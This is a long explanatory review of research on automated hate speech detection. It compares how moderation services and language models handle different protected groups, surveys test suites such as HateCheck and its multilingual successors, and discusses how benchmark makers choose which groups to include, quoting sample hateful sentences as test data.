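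Swearing also led Perspective to flag harmless texts. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, some of them enthusiastic compliments, compared with 17% for the older GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

### Twitch's automatic chat filter

The streaming site Twitch has a chat filter called AutoMod, which streamers can adjust. Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested it between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). They set the discrimination filters to their strictest level and used chatbots to send more than 107,000 messages from four datasets in channels that nobody else could see.

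Twitch's AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. On the two datasets of implied hate, it caught only 6% to 7%. In a separate comparison, seven general language models each caught at least 72% of the hate when given Twitch's guidelines, while AutoMod caught 24%. Some of those models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

Twitch's guidelines mention "certain protections for age", but none of the four filters that Shukla and colleagues tested covers age. The table shows how much hate each filter caught in its own category.

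| Filter | All three datasets | Texts written to fool detectors | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 19.0% | 25.8% | 3.9% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 17.5% | 25.3% | 5.7% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 12.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% |
| Disability | 10.6% | 44.2% | 2.9% |

According to the paper's introduction, the filters caught the least hate in the category of race, ethnicity and religion, but its results show that they caught even less in the disability category. Results for disability also varied the most, from the best result of any filter on one dataset to the worst on another.

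Slurs explain much of this. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group's ordinary name with a slur, and AutoMod then blocked all of them. Such a filter will protect a group better if its attackers usually use well-known slurs than if they rely on stereotypes.

The same reliance on particular words also causes false alarms. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when people use them in an empowering way. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around them. Twitch's AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because the phrases were hand-picked, these rates don't apply to harmless chat in general. AutoMod also held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a message that said trans students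 should have a separate class so as not to "gross me out".

### Reclaimed slurs in a 2026 audit

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women respectively. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way.

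The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored highest on the slur for women. Nearly every system scored below zero on the slur for Black people, even though race is the most commonly named characteristic in hate speech datasets.

WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. It was built to check requests to chatbots, so social media posts are an unusual test for it. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other systems, because the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a post often doesn't reveal. Three of the moderation systems also reported only whether a text broke their rules, and Chance and Chang counted each violation as a judgement that the slur was derogatory.

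Although the audit appeared in November 2026, its models were much older. They included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest.

### What has changed since the tests

None of these audits tested the strongest models of late 2026. The September 2026 comparison of four language models on HateCheck is more recent, but it covers only HateCheck's seven groups. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms and catch more implied hate, but no comparable results exist for them on the wider lists of groups.

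Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective in February 2026. The service closes on December 31, after which nobody will be able to repeat these tests on it.

Even before Perspective closed, repeating a test of it could give different results, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* describes an earlier study in which the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49% when the same collection was sent to a later version. To preserve some of the record, *Bye Bye Perspective API* provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to look for differences in how Perspective scored the groups in those datasets, but they can't get new scores for sentences about groups the datasets left out.

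## What happens when the list of protected groups is given to a language model

Customers of the moderation services in those audits could not change which groups the services protect. With a general language model, a platform can supply a list of groups along with each post, so in principle it could extend protection to older people by adding one word to the list. This approach has worked well for some groups and poorly for others. When researchers gave one model a definition of hate speech that listed sex but not immigration status, it missed more attacks on immigrants and still missed many attacks on women.

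### From labelled examples to written instructions

Changing the rules for a traditional classifier means retraining it because, as OpenAI explains, the classifier isn't given the policy and learns the rules only from human labels. Training can take a lot of data. To improve an early version of its moderation service, OpenAI added 69,000 artificial sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as "black blanket".

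OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that read a developer's own policy. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, with four to six short borderline examples. A list of ten characteristics takes up very little of that space. Explaining the stereotypes and coded insults that people use against each group would take up much more, and the guide warns that an overly long policy can confuse the model.

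These models also make mistakes. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model received several policies at once and classified 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them. A single wrong answer made the whole text count as a failure, so accuracy on individual policies was higher. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

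Reading and reasoning about a policy is also slow. *LPG* (2026) measured moderation models that write out their reasoning and found them more than ten times slower than the alternatives. OpenAI therefore suggests using a small, fast classifier to choose which posts the larger model checks. But if the small classifier doesn't recognise attacks on older people, the larger model may never receive them, even if its policy covers age.

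### The lists in current moderation models

Llama Guard is a family of free moderation models that Meta built mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the hate policy for Llama Guard 4, and Meta also publishes the first version's shorter list of protected groups. The table compares both versions with OpenAI's models.

| Model or service | Characteristics in its hate policy | Can developers edit the list? |
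|---|---|---|
| First Llama Guard | Race, color, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, disability | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Race, color, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease | Yes |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability, caste | No |
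| gpt-oss-safeguard | None built in | Developers write their own |

None of the three built-in lists includes age or immigration status. The first Llama Guard's list is open-ended, because it introduces the characteristics with the word "like". Llama Guard 4's list has the same ten characteristics as Meta's rules for Facebook posts, plus color, but leaves out the partial protection those rules give to migrants and older people. Llama Guard 4's policy also bans content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes" and doesn't specify which groups this applies to, so the ban could cover a stereotype about pensioners.

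OpenAI's service labels attacks on unprotected groups "harassment", so a website that checks only the "hate" score could miss an attack on pensioners that the service had flagged.

Developers can give Llama Guard 4 the full description of each category or just a name, such as "S10: Hate". With only the name, the model has to rely on the definition it learned in training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to replace the model's built-in categories to make it apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. But a model may still apply what it learned before, even when the text of the policy is replaced.

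### Why four accurate models treated women differently

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models on HateCheck for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They first asked each model, without defining hate speech, to label every sentence as hateful or non-hateful and give a brief reason. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on non-hateful ones.

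They then compared the seven groups on the 421 templates that are worded identically for all of them. In the table, a group's excess misses are its miss rate minus the average miss rate for the other six groups, in percentage points. The last column shows how often changing only the group's name changed the model's answer on a hateful template.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants | Answer depended on the group |
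|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9% |

DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap for women, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap. Picking the model with the best overall score would have been a poor way to find one that treats women equally.

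Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful templates when they targeted women, or about 10%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other six groups. Chance could explain MiniMax's small gap for women and DeepSeek's gap for immigrants, but not the gaps for women in the other three models.

Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but it labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech because it targeted them as a group. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 missed the attack on women but caught the same attack on another group, its explanations described the first as personal or as not targeting a group, and the second as an attack on a protected group. DeepSeek's explanations did the same in 9 of 16 such templates.

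Some of these answers are more defensible than they look. English speakers routinely say "that woman" just to identify someone, but "that Muslim" draws attention to the person's religion, even when the rest of the sentence is the same. "I really am just going to murder that woman", which HateCheck labels hateful, could therefore be a threat against one person whose sex is incidental. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

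Hy4's output gave a different explanation for its errors on immigrants, though this may not be their actual cause. The output described "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate political commentary.

A language model's stated reason may not be the cause of its answer. Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the criteria a model presents to its users. They sorted the reasons with keyword patterns, which can misclassify a sentence. The difference in error rates doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true.

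Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would not solve the problem either, because the models' confidence in their wrong answers did not differ consistently between groups. MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its errors.

The models also flagged sentences that HateCheck labels non-hateful. All four made the same mistake on 26 sentences, when chance would predict about three, and 24 of these were attacks on individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage." Without a definition, the models classified more general abuse as hate speech than HateCheck does, and some of them classified fewer attacks on women as hate speech.

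### What changed when the models got a definition

Wang and Song then repeated the test on the shared templates, adding one line to the prompt with HateCheck's definition of hate speech and its ten protected characteristics. The definition lists sex, so adding it should have closed the gap if the models had only lacked the information that women were protected.

| Model and group | Excess misses without definition | Excess misses with definition | Change, with 95% interval |
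|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The gaps for women remained, as did most of the explanations. When given the definition, DeepSeek still described the threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, but it labelled the same threat hateful for all six other groups.

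Wang and Song's conclusion that the definition left the gap for women unchanged is a little too strong. Both estimates fell, and the intervals are wide enough to include either no improvement or a useful one of about four points. The results do clearly show that a gap remained in both models.

The result for immigrants is clearer. Hy4 missed 13 attacks that it had caught before, and the reason in its output was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". The definition does leave them out, and a human moderator who followed it closely might have given the same answers, although HateCheck counts them as errors.

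Wang and Song see a general pattern in which models follow a list when it leaves a group out but not when it includes one. The evidence that models follow omissions comes from one model and one group. Their failure to follow inclusions may have more to do with the sentences than with the list. Hy4 caught about 90% of the attacks on women without a definition, so it already treated women as a group that people can target. Its explanations focused on whether a sentence attacked women as a group or just one woman, which can't be determined from a list of characteristics. A rule that "women like you" counts as an attack on women might work better, but the experiment tested only one definition.

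All four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested them only in English, on short artificial sentences. The results don't show whether the best American models have the same gap, or how often any of these models would miss misogyny in real posts.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) also tested whether a written policy can override a model's own judgement. They asked two small, older models whether to remove or allow 500 of the Davidson tweets, first with no policy and then with a lenient one that banned only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics. Llama 3.1 changed its answer on 51% of the tweets it had first chosen to remove, and Mistral 7B on 73%. Barreto and colleagues count every unchanged answer as resistance to the policy. That overstates the problem, because some of those tweets probably broke the lenient policy too and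 should have been removed.

### Adding Trump voters, furries and homeless people

Editing the list worked much better in *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system stores a detailed hate speech policy, searches it for passages relevant to each post, and gives those passages to a language model tuned to rely on supplied documents. All four researchers worked for Contextual AI, which makes the system, and one had helped create HateCheck.

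They adapted HateCheck's templates to three groups that policies often leave out: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with animal characters). This produced 354 hateful and 106 harmless sentences about each group. They then added the three groups to the policy's list of protected identities without retraining the model.

The table shows the share of attacks each system caught. The comparison uses only the services' hate categories. The figures for the last three systems were calculated from their published accuracy and F1 scores.

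| System | Trump voters | Furries | Homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI, with the groups added | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 81% | 78% | At least 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 20% | 48% |
| Perspective | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The comparison favours Contextual AI, because only its system was told to protect these groups. OpenAI's policy classes an attack on furries as harassment, so leaving it out of the hate category is not a mistake. Willats and colleagues also didn't change Llama Guard's policy. They said its interface didn't allow changes to the protected groups, although Meta's instructions describe how to edit the categories in the current version.

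OpenAI's results also show that a published list can be a poor guide to what a service flags. Its hate category names neither poverty nor housing, yet the service put almost every attack on homeless people in that category. It also caught all 2,563 hateful sentences in the original HateCheck, including those about immigrants, another group missing from its list. (HateCheck had been public for about four years by then, so OpenAI may have trained on it.)

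Willats and colleagues then removed one group at a time from their policy and relabelled the attacks on that group as acceptable. The system's classifications closely matched the new labels. When they removed homeless people from the policy, for example, the system classified 453 of the 460 sentences about them as acceptable.

But removing one group from the list also made the system catch fewer attacks on another. With all three groups on the list, the system caught 333 of the 354 attacks on Trump voters. It caught 306 after the researchers removed furries and 301 after they removed homeless people, although Trump voters were still on the list. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping wording in the policy caused the drop. A platform that edits its list would need to retest the groups it didn't change.

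This success is compatible with the result for women, because Contextual AI's policy named the new groups and included explanations and examples, while HateCheck's definition gives only characteristics such as "sex". The system may also have had little or no gap for women. Its paper lists 171 misses on HateCheck, but the accuracy and recall it reports are consistent with 17. Even if all 17 were attacks on women, the system would have missed less than 5% of the attacks on women.

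### A longer policy on antisemitism

A policy can also define hate against one group in detail. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight downloadable models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic, using the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Many governments have adopted this definition, but critics object that some of its examples could restrict criticism of Israel.

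Adding the short definition to the prompt barely helped. One model's F1 score rose by 0.03, while most of the others stayed the same or got slightly worse. Adding IHRA's examples as well improved most models, but two got worse. When Patel and colleagues asked each model to define antisemitism, neither of those two mentioned IHRA, while most of the others did. A written policy may therefore work best when a model has already learned it, which would disadvantage groups that few policies mention. Results from only eight models are weak evidence for this, however.

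The biggest gains came from telling the models how to think about each tweet. The prompt asked them to look for sarcasm, coded language and quotations, to check whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and to judge the writer's attitude towards Jews. With these steps, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66, which was 0.09 higher than with the policy alone. (Each result was a majority vote over 30 runs.)

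The steps also included a reminder to apply the IHRA definition. Most models seemed to do slightly better without the reminder, even though the correct answers were based on that definition. The questions about the writer's purpose were more useful. They address a problem similar to the one Wang and Song found with sentences about women, where the models had to judge a sentence's purpose as well as identify the group it named.

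The models still made basic mistakes. They flagged some tweets because a typo for "likes" spelled an antisemitic slur, and they often misread news reports and quotations.

### Learning the exceptions from examples

Written policies rarely cover every exception, such as when a reclaimed slur is acceptable. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tried to fill these gaps automatically. Their method starts with the official policy, finds the model's mistakes on 240 to 480 labelled examples, and adds rules to correct them. In each section of the policy, the model checks for exceptions before it checks for violations. Each rule also includes the cases where it does not apply.

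The order matters because a harmless post and a hateful one often share the same words. A rule that flags a slur could catch several missed attacks but also flag people who quote the slur to condemn it. Badhe and Tiwari therefore counted both how many errors each new rule fixed and how many correct answers it made wrong.

Across two hate speech datasets and one of consumer contracts, the extra rules raised the average F1 by 4 to 11 points. They also cut the rate of false alarms on texts about particular groups by up to 24 points. The model needed no retraining, but the method depends on human labels. If the few hundred labeled examples include no posts about Roma, the method has no errors about Roma to learn from.

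### Testing detectors against Facebook's rules

Platforms also need to know whether a detector follows their own rules, which general datasets don't show. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected 7,704 hateful and harmless examples covering each of the 41 hate speech rules Facebook had in November 2022. The rules describe kinds of attack, such as comparing people to animals or excluding them from jobs, so the dataset tests part of the policy that a list of groups leaves out.

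Zheng and colleagues tested Perspective, OpenAI's service and two downloadable classifiers without giving them the rules. On average, the four detectors missed 34% of the hateful examples in each of Facebook's two most serious tiers, 59% in the third and 52% in the fourth. OpenAI's service did best overall but missed half the hateful examples in the third tier. Most of the detectors also wrongly flagged many harmless examples, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen ones that resembled hateful examples.

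Training on examples of the rules helped. Adding half of HateModerate to a classifier's training data cut the share of hateful examples it missed from 45% to 22% on a test drawn from the other half, and from 44% to 19% on HateCheck. But HateModerate includes 457 sentences from HateCheck, so the classifier may have been trained on some of the sentences it was tested on.

The HateModerate dataset took 28 graduate students about seven weeks of work, spread over seven months, and Facebook's rules have changed since then. One example most detectors missed, "MAKE WOMEN PROPERTY AGAIN!!!!", broke a rule against comparing people to certain objects. Meta dropped its ban on comparing women to property in January 2025, so a classifier trained on HateModerate would learn a rule that no longer applies.

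## How benchmark makers choose groups, and attempts to widen the list

Benchmark designers have to choose which groups to include before they write any test sentences. They can base the choice on which groups the law protects, how often people attack a group, how much harm the attacks do, or what the communities themselves say. These criteria often lead to different lists, and most of the test suites that followed HateCheck mix them.

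### Four criteria

Researchers who take their list of groups from the law don't have to rank groups themselves, because a legislature has already debated the list. Companies that have to obey the law also need to know whether their detectors cover everyone it protects. The main objection is that laws differ between countries. *Hate Speech Criteria* gives the example of Belgium and the Netherlands, where a detector built to support Belgian law would have to cover groups defined by language, but a Dutch one would not. Researchers still have choices to make when they follow a single country's law. For *SEAHateCheck*, local experts used national legislation as a guide and left age off the list for the Philippines, although a 2016 Philippine law bans age discrimination in employment.

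Choosing groups by how often they are attacked focuses testing on where most of the abuse is, but it leaves out small groups, however badly people treat them. Suppose one group makes up 1% of a country's population and receives 2% of the attacks, while another makes up 50% and receives 25%. The larger group receives over twelve times as many attacks in total, but the smaller one receives four times as many per member.

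A list based on harm would favour groups for whom abuse tends to lead to something worse, such as violence or exclusion from work. *Hate Speech Criteria* argues that hateful sentences can have far greater consequences for groups without power than for those who control the narrative. But there is no agreed unit for comparing the harm that abuse does to Sikhs with the harm it does to disabled people, so any ranking depends heavily on who does it.

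Researchers can also ask the people concerned, who know which insults they receive and which ones outsiders miss. But researchers first have to decide whom to ask, so a group that nobody thought of stays off the list. Groups with well-funded organisations are also easier to reach than homeless people. Members of a group may disagree about the categories. Many deaf people, for example, do not consider themselves disabled.

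### Political affiliation and pregnancy

HateDay found that political hate was among the most common kinds of hate speech on Twitter, yet few hate speech laws cover it. Choosing groups by how often they are targeted would therefore put political groups near the top of a benchmark's list, but following criminal law would usually leave them out.

Considering harm isn't enough to decide whether a benchmark should include supporters of political parties. Calls to kill a party's supporters can encourage violence, but contempt for a party is an ordinary part of democratic politics. A detector that flagged "Greens are ruining this country" would interfere with the kind of speech that free speech law tries hardest to protect. Asking the communities whether they should be included wouldn't help much, since every party would probably want protection for its own voters.

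A reasonable compromise is to include political groups but report their results separately, so that platforms that don't protect them can ignore those results. Benchmark makers could also limit the hateful examples to threats and dehumanising language, which most platforms would want to catch anyway.

Pregnancy is closer to the opposite case. It is on Britain's list largely because employers sack pregnant women, a serious harm that a hate speech detector won't prevent. HateCheck's definition also includes pregnancy. None of the studies of real posts described earlier counts attacks on pregnant women separately. Such attacks are probably rare, and some are really about another trait, as when immigrants are accused of coming to a country to give birth and claim benefits.

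HateCheck has no sentences about pregnancy or age. The omission of age is harder to defend, because some criminal laws and several platforms' rules list age as a protected characteristic, and insults such as "boomer remover" show that people attack older people as a group.

### Should tests cover men, white people and Christians?

Most laws that protect a characteristic protect everyone who has it, so a ban on inciting racial hatred covers white people too. Benchmarks often cover only some of the groups that a characteristic defines. HateCheck includes women but not men, and the Dynamic dataset excludes attacks on people solely for being male or white. Facebook has tried both treating all groups alike and giving some of them priority.

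In June 2017 the news organisation ProPublica published training material for Facebook's moderators. One slide had a quiz question about which of three groups the company protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Facebook protected race, sex and several other traits, as well as groups defined by two protected traits. A group defined by one protected trait and one unprotected trait lost most of that protection. ProPublica explained in a later article that this applied to black children because Facebook did not protect age.

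This rule had some strange results. Facebook left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims because it targeted only some Muslims. It deleted a Black Lives Matter activist's post that began "All white people are racist" and disabled her account for a week. (Meta's current rule on age would protect Black children, because the attack also mentions race.)

Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that Facebook's approach would "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, defended it as a way to apply consistent standards to users worldwide who disagree about what is acceptable.

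By 2020 Facebook's software was deleting many posts without human review. That June, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms it removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported this from internal documents in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. They also spoke to Black users who avoided the word "white" when discussing racism because the software often took their posts down.

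Facebook responded by scoring attacks according to how harmful it thought they were. "Gay people are disgusting" became a higher priority for automatic removal than "Men are pigs". The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which cut deletions by about 10,000 a day. Facebook kept the same list of protected traits and still counted these comments as hate speech, and users could still report them.

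Supporters of equal treatment can point out that the dominant group varies by place. Christians are a majority in the United States and a minority in Pakistan, and the same post can reach both countries. A rule that protects everyone is also easier to explain, and it matches laws such as the Dutch one, which does not always distinguish between dominant groups and others. Users who see a platform delete an insult to one group but keep the same insult to another may reasonably conclude that the platform is biased.

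Critics reply that the same words have different effects depending on their target, because an insult to gay people often adds to a history of exclusion and an insult to men rarely does. They also argue that strictly enforcing rules against attacks on white people silences Black people who describe racism. *Hate Speech Criteria* takes a middle position, counting attacks on a dominant group as hate speech only under stricter conditions, such as when they call for violence.

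Much of this dispute is about what platforms should delete, and benchmark makers can avoid taking a side by publishing separate results for each group. Testing majority groups is useful even if they need less protection. Part of Facebook's problem in 2020 was false alarms on posts about white people, which a test with no sentences about them could not have revealed. Pairs such as "White people are vermin" and "White people benefit from racism" would show whether a detector can distinguish hatred from criticism.

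### Different groups for different languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* covers seven groups in each of its ten languages, chosen to suit each language's culture. Women, gay people and trans people appear in all ten lists. The Dutch, French, Italian and Mandarin lists stay close to the original HateCheck's seven groups, while others differ more.

| Language | Groups added | Groups dropped |
|---|---|---|
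| German | Jewish people | Muslims |
| Polish | Jewish people, Asian people | Muslims, Black people |
| Portuguese and Spanish | Jewish people, Indigenous people | Muslims, immigrants |
| Hindi | Lower-caste people, people from north-east India | Disabled people, immigrants |

Each list stayed at seven groups, so adding one meant removing another. The German suite can reveal that a detector is weak at recognizing hate against Jewish people, but not hate against Muslims. The definition of hate speech includes age, yet the lists for Hindi, Mandarin and the seven European languages contain no age group.

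The suite's designers tested a model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. In French it did worst on gay people, with an average F1 of 56.4 out of 100, and best on women, with 70.9. In Italian it did worst on disabled people, and in Mandarin on Black people. The tests in these three languages cover essentially the same seven groups, so the choice of groups doesn't explain why the weakest group differs. A company that finds its detector's weakest group in one language can't assume it will be the weakest in another.

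Das, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *HateCheckHIn*, went further for Hindi and tested ten groups: Hindus, Muslims, Bangladeshis, Pakistanis, Dalits, lower-caste people, women, gay people, British people and eunuchs, the paper's term for a gender identity. They used the UN's open-ended definition of hate speech and gave no reason for picking these ten. The list includes Hindus, India's majority, but no disabled people or age groups.

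HateCheckHIn also found a gap in accuracy between two groups defined by national origin, which a test with only one nationality would have missed. A model trained on Hindi tweets from a 2021 contest labelled 45.4% of the sentences about Pakistanis correctly but only 24.4% of those about Bangladeshis. There were 39 more sentences about Pakistanis, but even if the model got all 39 right, it would still have scored about 41% on the other sentences about Pakistanis.

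Perspective had a different pattern. It was right on 79.6% of the sentences about gay people, 70.5% about Muslims, 63.2% about Hindus, 53.7% about Dalits and 51.1% about British people, the lowest of all. It was less accurate for the Hindu majority than for the Muslim minority. These figures combine missed hate with false alarms, and both systems date from 2021, so they are weak evidence about current detectors.

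A detector also has to apply the list of protected groups correctly in each language tested. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a definition that named the protected characteristics. In most languages other than English, the model still classified more than half of the attacks on unprotected groups, such as politicians, as hate speech. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but newer models need the same check in each language.

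### Older people in Singapore and people with HIV in Vietnam

For *SGHateCheck*, Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) combined two of the criteria. They started from Singapore's law on religious harmony and a section of its Penal Code, then asked local experts which groups people target. The resulting tests cover 14 groups in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, including older people, a group HateCheck lacks.

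The researchers trained five models on existing hate speech datasets and tested them on all 14 groups. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for eight of the groups.

| Group | Average of five models | Best model (Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 0.389 | 0.462 |
| Mentally ill people | 0.432 | 0.578 |
| Buddhists | 0.441 | 0.544 |
| Christians | 0.454 | 0.596 |
| Indians | 0.483 | 0.651 |
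| Women | 0.509 | 0.648 |
| Chinese people | 0.514 | 0.699 |
| Muslims | 0.532 | 0.720 |

Older people came last of all 14 groups, even though one of the training datasets, in Malay, named age in its definition. The test sentences came from templates shared by all the groups, so this is some of the most direct evidence that leaving age out of a test can hide a weakness. However, most of the models missed nearly all of the hate in Tamil, and one missed nearly all of it in every language, which lowers every average.

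In Singapore, detectors scored higher for the Chinese majority than for the Malay and Indian minorities, but lower for Christians than for Muslims. Together with the Hindi results, this suggests that detectors do not consistently favour either majorities or minorities. A group's prominence in the training data may matter more.

*SEAHateCheck* extended the approach in March 2026 to Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam. Thailand and Vietnam have age on their lists, the Philippines and Vietnam have people living with HIV, and Thailand has vulnerable workers. (The paper contradicts itself about disability in Indonesia, which its table of categories leaves out and its text includes.)

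On the machine-written part of the suite, models averaged between 0.70 and 0.78 for religion and ethnicity but often scored below 0.60 for disability and HIV status. Training the models on hate speech from social media narrowed the gap only a little. The score for HIV status rose from 0.52 to 0.65, while scores for religion and ethnicity mostly rose above 0.80. Even the strongest systems in the study, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, did worse on age and HIV status in some languages.

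Part of that gap may come from the test itself. When native speakers checked a sample of the machine-written sentences, only 72% sounded natural and had the right label, group and sentence type. HIV status appears only in the Tagalog and Vietnamese tests, while religion appears in every language, so comparing the two groups also means comparing different sets of languages.

### Machine-written tests and 600 descriptors

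Because a template has to fit every group, it leaves out what is specific to each one, however long the list of groups is. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their templates can't express some forms of hate, such as ways of demeaning a transgender person. Language models make it easy to write sentences about a particular group.

ToxiGen, which the audits of commercial services used, was an early example. It contains about 274,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3, with some steered towards wording that would fool a classifier. The groups include Native Americans, Mexicans, and people with physical or cognitive disabilities, but no age group and no majority group such as Christians or white people.

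Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, kept HateCheck's seven groups but changed the sentences. They asked GPT-3.5 for 40 messages for most combinations of group and type of test, then used a second model to discard those that didn't fit, which left 4,731. Some contain stereotypes about a particular group that a template shared across groups would not include, such as the claim that Black people depend on welfare.

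HateBERT, an older classifier trained on abusive language, gave HateCheck's hateful sentences an average score of 0.911 but the new ones only 0.765. It missed "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure." A version trained on ToxiGen labelled most of the messages non-hateful, and its F1 was only 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the original. Training on implied hate against 13 groups did not enable it to detect the stereotypes about these seven groups.

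The new labels are less reliable than HateCheck's. Jin and colleagues had people check only the messages about trans people and those that named no protected group, and about 93% of these had the intended label. A test with 7% of its labels wrong can't be used to reliably compare two detectors that each make errors 3% of the time.

GPT-3.5 also had trouble separating protected groups from unprotected ones. When asked for abuse of an unprotected group, which the test would label non-hateful, it wrote "All heterosexuals should be eradicated from society." HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation, so the sentence is hateful unless the definition covers only minorities.

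HolisticBias, which Eric Smith and colleagues at Meta published in 2022, has the longest list, with nearly 600 descriptors in 13 categories, including age, body type, social class and political ideology. The researchers built the list with help from experts and people the terms describe, so it comes closest to meeting the fourth criterion, asking the communities. Templates turn the descriptors into more than 450,000 sentences.

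HolisticBias measures bias in language models and is not a hate speech test. Its sentences are mostly ordinary statements in which someone mentions who they are. They can show that a detector wrongly flags "I'm a deaf grandmother", but not that it misses an attack on deaf people. To test for missed attacks, someone would have to write hateful templates to use with its list of identity terms.

### Combined identities

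None of these HateCheck successors lists a combined group such as Black women or disabled immigrants. HolisticBias comes closer because it pairs descriptors with nouns that often indicate sex or age, as in "deaf grandmother".

Adding a combined group to a template suite takes about as much work as adding any other group, but the result is useful only alongside the results for the groups it combines. If a detector misses 5% of the attacks on women, 5% of those on Black people and 15% of those on Black women, the combination has caused a problem that neither single-group score reveals. Shah found much lower accuracy for Black women, which suggests that such problems exist, although a shortage of labelled examples may explain that result.

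There are too many pairs of identity groups to test them all, and some, such as Buddhist Muslims, make little sense. Benchmark makers would do better to ask campaigners which combinations attract distinctive abuse and write test sentences for those.

### What a longer list costs

Labelling is the most obvious burden. Three native speakers reviewed each of the 16,415 template sentences for *SEAHateCheck*, making 49,245 judgements in total. The researchers kept the 13,579 sentences on which all three agreed with the intended label and found nothing wrong with the wording. They checked only 400 of their 19,802 machine-written sentences, which took much less work but left most of those labels unverified.

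Disagreement over labels can also increase when a test suite adds new groups and languages. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, most annotators disagreed with the expert's label on 21.2% of the French sentences but only 0.7% of the Italian ones. The experts blamed annotators for not following the guidelines, for example by labelling abuse of unprotected groups as hateful, and kept all the sentences. The experts may have been right, but a detector that always agreed with the majority of French annotators would score only about 79% on the French test.

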